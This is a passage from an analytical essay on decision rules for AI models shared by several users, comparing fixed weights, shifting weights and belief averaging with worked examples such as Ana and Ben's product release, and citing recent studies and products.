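Planning and separate calls hardly changed privacy, and the final check stopped the remaining leaks. The earlier steps improved utility, since the check neither helped nor blocked any authorised user. The size of this improvement depends partly on the test conditions. When a different model played the users, Yang and colleagues measured a utility of 78.2 for DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own, compared with 59.7 before.

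The perfect privacy scores are less impressive than they look, because the final check and the scoring use essentially the same test, a search for listed pieces of text. A reply that spelled out a salary in words would pass both if the list gave it only in figures, and so would a hint that pay cuts were coming. A real organisation would also have to list its secrets in advance, which is easier for passwords than for plans and opinions.

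In instruction following, too, the code that requests revisions uses the same checks as the scoring, but most of the improvement came before any revision. When requests conflicted, GPT-4.1 nano's accuracy was 31% on its own, 72% with planning and separate calls, and 78% after revisions.

This approach uses much more computation because it makes about one call per user in each round instead of one for the whole group. In the DeepSeek access-control tests, it still finished 11% sooner than the model alone, because the calls ran at the same time and each covered a shorter conversation.

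### Ranking people by authority

Harness-MU and the instruction-following scenario both settle conflicts by rank. In the weighted sum, the higher-ranking user's weight is so large that no benefit to lower-ranking users can outweigh it. The rule is easy to apply because the assistant doesn't have to compare how much a decision matters to Ana with how much it matters to Ben. Neither gains by exaggerating how strongly they feel, but they could still gain by claiming a higher rank, so the assistant needs a reliable record of who has authority over what.

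Job titles are a poor substitute for such a record. Yang and colleagues ran a version of the test in which the person with the most junior title had the most authority, and told the models that authority followed responsibility for the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5's execution accuracy was 6.7 points lower than in a version where titles and authority matched. The other three models in the comparison did about equally well in both versions.

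Yang and colleagues argue that authority should come from explicit rules about ownership, delegation and consent, and that users should be able to contest an assistant's decisions. They don't recommend a fixed hierarchy for real assistants. Ranking people by seniority alone could reinforce inequalities of power within an organisation.

A ranking also doesn't account for how much the lower-ranking person loses. If Ben ranks above Ana, the assistant books the morning train without waiting for the union's notice. Compared with waiting, Ben expects to gain 0.74 and Ana expects to lose 4.24, each on their own scale. Giving Ben authority over the budget and Ana authority over her talk wouldn't resolve the disagreement, because the booking affects both the budget and the talk.

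The rule fails when people of equal rank want incompatible things. Fan and colleagues' formula requires the assistant to meet every core goal of every user at the highest rank. If Ana and Ben share that rank, and she insists on arriving the evening before while he insists on not paying for a hotel, no booking meets both goals, so the formula has no solution.

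## Which rule suits a shared assistant

A shared office assistant can apply the fixed-weight rule afresh to every decision. The shifting-weight rule requires much more: a known group has to accept a policy in advance and keep to it as the evidence comes in. Today's group assistants provide little of this:

| Assumption | Which rules depend on it | In today's group assistants |
|---|---|---|
| The principals are known and stay the same | All three | Accounts have names, but membership changes |
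| People's utilities share a scale | All three, if "equal weights" is to mean anything | No |
| The assistant knows everyone's prior | Belief averaging and shifting weights | No |
| The principals agree on a policy in advance | Mainly shifting weights | Usually one person sets it |
| The agreement is binding | Mainly shifting weights | No |
| Nobody intervenes later | Mainly shifting weights | No, and people can stop or redirect a task |

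### What the products provide

Slack and Microsoft Teams identify each writer by account, so an assistant can usually tell who sent a message. Deciding who counts as a principal is harder. Anthropic's *How Claude Tag works* describes a running session as belonging to everyone in its Slack thread, and the channel in its example has 19 members. Anyone with edit access to a shared ChatGPT project can invite others. If a third colleague joins Ana and Ben after four months, someone has to decide what share of the weight she gets. The shifting-weight rule also requires the probability she would have assigned to everything the assistant has seen so far, and by then she knows what happened.

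An assistant can also lose track of who believes what. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants built around one user that came to involve other people. Some of these assistants credited information to the wrong person or merged several people's beliefs. In spoken conversation, some mistook a nearby voice for the user's, which let a bystander alter a request. Once an assistant has merged Ana's 60% and Ben's 20%, it can no longer tell which of them predicted better.

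Comparable utilities are no easier to obtain, and the formula from Yang and colleagues needs weights that are already set. An assistant could ask everyone to rate each option from 0 to 10 and assume they all use the scale the same way. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (Du, 2026) uses ratings to test how language models choose for two people, and lists the assumption that the ratings are comparable among its limitations. A team might accept that assumption for lunch orders, where a mistake does little harm.

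To use people's priors, an assistant has to record them before the evidence comes in. According to OpenAI's *Using @ChatGPT in Slack and Microsoft Teams*, ChatGPT has no memory in those apps at launch, so it can't keep a forecasting record. Claude does keep notes, but Ben could delete any forecast in them that was reducing his influence. SpaceXSI's *Team Bots* (2026) describes shared assistants that keep a separate memory for each user and keep each user's conversations private. Such a bot could store everyone's prior safely, but only the bot would have access to all of them, and Critch and Russell assume that the principals know one another's priors.

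The group rarely chooses the policy together. An administrator writes the instructions for @ChatGPT. In a Slack channel, one member can give Claude a standing instruction that applies to everyone's threads there. A Claude Tag thread keeps the connections, skills and plugins it started with, even if an administrator changes the settings while it is running. In principle, developers could fix a decision rule in the same way, but at present the loser of a bet could cancel it by redirecting the work.

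### A product release under three rules

An invented example shows how much the choice of rule can matter. Ana and Ben's assistant has to decide whether to release a product now or wait. Ana is sure that the product is sound and that each test has a 90% chance of passing. Ben is sure that it has a serious flaw and gives each test a 60% chance. Both treat the tests as independent. The value of each option depends on who is right:

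| | Release: Ana, Ben | Wait: Ana, Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ana is right | 10, 5 | 6, 10 |
| Ben is right | 4, 0 | 6, 10 |

Four tests pass. Ana's beliefs gave this a probability of 0.9⁴, or about 0.656, and Ben's gave it 0.6⁴, or about 0.130. If they started with equal weights, Ana now has 0.656 / (0.656 + 0.130), or 83.5%, and Ben has 16.5%. The rules give these scores, which are comparable only within a row because the last row adds up two people's utilities without halving them:

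| Rule | Release | Wait | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, each person's own beliefs | 5.00 | 8.00 | Wait |
| Shifting weights, each person's own beliefs | 8.35 | 6.66 | Release |
| Averaged beliefs, fixed weights | 13.2 | 16.0 | Wait |

With fixed weights and separate beliefs, Ben's view counts just as much however bad his predictions are. He is certain of his 60%, so no number of passed tests changes his mind, and the assistant would still wait after 400. This rule protects Ben from losing his say through bad luck, but it rewards him for refusing to learn.

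Under shifting weights, Ana's wishes count about five times as much as Ben's because she predicted well. If the assistant were instead certain that Ana was right but counted both people equally, it would wait, because waiting would be worth 16 in total and release only 15. The shifting-weight calculation leaves out the 5 that Ben would get from release if Ana is right, because Ben gives that possibility no chance. The assistant would still release the product if that figure were −100.

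A defender of the rule would judge it by what Ana and Ben each expect before the tests. With equal starting weights and four tests planned, the rule releases the product only if all four pass. Ana expects 8.62 from this and Ben expects 8.70, compared with 6 and 10 if the assistant always waits. Ben gives up only 1.30 by his own estimate, because he sees a 13% chance of four passes. If the assistant ignored the tests and released the product with a probability of 13%, Ben would lose the same amount but Ana would expect only 6.52. Making the release depend on the tests therefore gives Ana much more for the same expected loss to Ben.

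Belief averaging gives Ana's beliefs more weight because of her record, but weights both people's interests equally. In this case it favours waiting. Suppose instead that, if Ana is right, release is worth 9 to Ben and waiting is worth 8. The scores under the other two rules stay the same, because those rules use only Ben's beliefs to evaluate his interests. Under belief averaging, release now scores about 16.5 and waiting about 14.3, so the assistant releases the product. Ben objects, but Ana is probably right, in which case release is better for him too.

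As in Dietrich's version of the duel, the order of averaging and updating matters. If the assistant averages what Ana and Ben believe after the tests, it is back at 50%, and waiting wins by 15 to 11.5. Dietrich warns that if a group updates inconsistently, people may be able to manipulate it by delaying information. Here Ana would want to hold back the test results until the assistant had averaged their opinions, and Ben would want to publish the results before then.

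Dietrich's geometric average avoids this problem, but it is defined only when there is at least one possibility that nobody rules out. Ana and Ben each rule out the other's view, so it is undefined for them. If each gave the other's view even a 1% chance, the geometric average would be 50% before the tests and 83.5% afterwards, whether the assistant averaged first or updated first.

One more test could change the decision. A failure is four times as likely on Ben's view as on Ana's, so if a fifth test failed, Ana's share would fall to 56%. Waiting would then be the best choice under all three rules, whichever values we use for Ben.

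### What a good forecasting record should earn

Giving good forecasters priority as well as trust makes mutually attractive bets possible and gives people a strong reason to think before they forecast. If Ben could stick to a forecast of a 60% pass rate without losing influence, he might not bother to look at the earlier test results.

But Ana may predict the tests well because she runs the testing team. That is a reason to believe her about the tests, not to put her interests above those of Ben, who may have to deal with the complaints if the product fails. Ben already loses some influence when the assistant trusts him less on the facts because of his record, since the facts affect what it does. The argument that priority persuades people to share an agent is also weak in an office where the employer has already chosen the assistant. The better default there is to use people's records only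 to decide how much to trust them on the facts.

Under the shifting-weight rule, a good record on train times would give a principal more weight in a decision about a product. A designer could instead keep separate records for tests, sales and travel, but each record would then contain fewer forecasts, so luck would matter more. Even if Ben is right about the flaw, there is a 13% chance that all four tests pass and make Ana look like the better forecaster.

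Using records in this way also gives people a reason to misreport their beliefs, as simple belief averaging does. A designer could reduce the problem by getting the pass rate from the history of similar products and asking Ana and Ben only what they want.

### Whether to offer explicit bets

An assistant could point out that Ana and Ben disagree about the tests, then propose a deal in which the product is released only if all four tests pass, and Ana takes over some of Ben's weekend shifts if any test fails. If taking over the shifts makes Ben 2 units better off and Ana 2 units worse off, Ben expects 10.44 and Ana expects 7.94. Both prefer this to always waiting, which gives Ben 10 and Ana 6, but Ben would have had no reason to agree without the shifts.

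Terms are also easier to refuse when they are stated openly. A rule that shifts weights in the background would settle the same disagreement, but Ben would not see what he had staked.

However, bets on a team's own work can corrupt it. Ana could choose easier tests, and Ben could report trivial failures. The shifting-weight theorem assumes that nobody can do this. Customers who would suffer from a faulty product are not parties to the bet. A junior employee may also find it hard to turn down a bet that a manager proposes through the assistant.

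An assistant should therefore suggest a bet only when both people own the stakes and neither controls the result. Ana and Ben could reasonably bet a lunch on whether there will be a rail strike. For the product release, they would do better to agree on the tests and the pass mark before anyone runs the tests.

### Whether to disclose the weights

People can't meaningfully accept a policy if they don't know how it will treat them, and the shifting-weight theorem assumes they do know. Disclosure also helps catch mistakes. If the assistant has credited Ben's forecast to Ana, Ben is unlikely to notice unless he can see that his weight has dropped.

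One objection to disclosing the exact weights is that it makes manipulation easier. In the release example, the shifting-weight assistant releases the product when Ana's share exceeds five sevenths, or about 71%. If Ben knows this and knows Ana's forecast, he can work out that raising his stated pass rate to about 72% would prevent the release. But keeping the weights secret gives only weak protection, because colleagues who use the assistant every day will notice whose requests it tends to follow.

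A more serious objection is that displaying the weights can reveal what someone told the bot in confidence. After four passes, the ratio of Ana's weight to Ben's is about 5.06, and the fourth root of that is 1.5. Anyone who knows that Ana said 90% and that the two started with equal weights can divide 90 by 1.5 and find that Ben said 60%. In a system like SpaceXSI's, which keeps individual conversations private, Ben would not have expected Ana to learn this.

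The assistant could publish the rule and the starting weights, and ask people before they forecast whether others may see the results. If Ben refuses, the assistant can leave his forecast out and still count his interests. It then has less information, but it avoids using a private remark to reduce his influence without his knowledge.

### When to ask the group

Du's experiment suggests that current models rarely ask unless someone tells them to. In each case, the model had to recommend one of five options for two people who had rated them. Du focused on 1,200 cases in which the option with the highest total rating differed from the option that was best for the less satisfied person. Half the cases used invented ratings, and half used real film ratings from the website MovieLens.

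When the prompt didn't mention who should decide how to combine the ratings, the models usually just picked an option. When it reserved that decision for the users, they almost never did. When it left the decision to the model, all three models picked an option every time, but they didn't agree on which one:

| Model | Picked an option, no instruction | Picked an option, users keep the decision | Highest total, model decides (invented ratings) | Highest total, model decides (film ratings) |
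|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.3% | 0.08% | 79.2% | 58.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97.9% | 0% | 52.8% | 40.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 96.1% | 0% | 81.0% | 86.0% |

In one case, option C had ratings of 1 and 9, and option D had 4 and 4. Left to decide, GPT and Qwen chose C, while Claude chose D. The models applied both rules correctly in all 1,500 trials in which Du told them which one to use, so they weren't simply making mistakes. When Du repeated an identical prompt, GPT changed its choice in 8% of cases and Claude in 20.4%. A team that says "just pick something fair" therefore leaves the rule partly to chance and partly to whoever chose the model.

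When the users kept the decision, the models nearly always explained which option each way of combining the ratings would select, then asked which way to use. Du calls this structured deferral. For the product release, the assistant could tell Ana and Ben that it would wait if Ana's record counted only towards the facts, and release if it also gave her wishes priority. They could then argue about whether her record should give her wishes priority, which is the point that divides them.

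Models can ask too often, and an assistant that asked about every lunch order would soon be more trouble than it was worth. When both people had the same favourite, GPT recommended it every time, but Qwen did so in only 82.8% of cases. When their favourites differed but both of Du's rules selected the same option, GPT recommended an option only 1% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Claude.

It also matters whom the assistant asks and when. The case Du prints labels the two sets of ratings "You" and "Other", so a model that asks the user for a rule lets one of the two people choose it. Even if the assistant asks both, once they have seen the ratings each can work out which rule produces their favourite, so Ana and Ben are more likely to agree on a rule before the tests than after four passes.

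So an assistant could settle small, reversible matters itself and tell everyone which rule it used. If a decision is hard to undo and reasonable rules give different answers, the assistant should ask everyone affected. It also needs a default in case nobody answers. Waiting to release a product would give Ben what he wants, even though it may seem like the safe choice, so the group should agree on the default in advance too.

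### Where shifting weights do fit

Critch and Russell mention contracts, treaties and joint ventures as well as robots, and some of these fit the theorem's assumptions much better than a Slack channel does. Two companies that set up a joint venture are named parties with their own advisers. They can exchange forecasts before signing, refuse the deal, and go to court if the other side breaks it.

Independent principals also have more need for a rule. If Ana and Ben can't agree, their manager can decide. *MPAC* (2026), which proposes a way for agents from different organisations to work together, points out that independent principals have nobody who can settle a conflict this way. Each side may have reasons to misreport, and each needs a record to check who decided what and why. For a shifting-weight contract, that record would have to include the original forecasts and every observation that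 changed the weights.

Suppose two companies share an agent that divides a marketing budget between two countries. One company thinks an independent index of consumer demand has a 70% chance of rising in any given quarter, and the other thinks the chance is 50%. If they start with equal weights and the index rises four times in a row, the first company's weight grows to 79%. Neither company has much influence over the index, and each can calculate beforehand how much weight it would lose in a bad year. If 79% is more control than the other company could accept, the two can write a lower ceiling into the contract.

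Treaties fit less well because, although governments can take as much advice as companies can, usually no court can force a country to accept losing influence over a powerful AI system.
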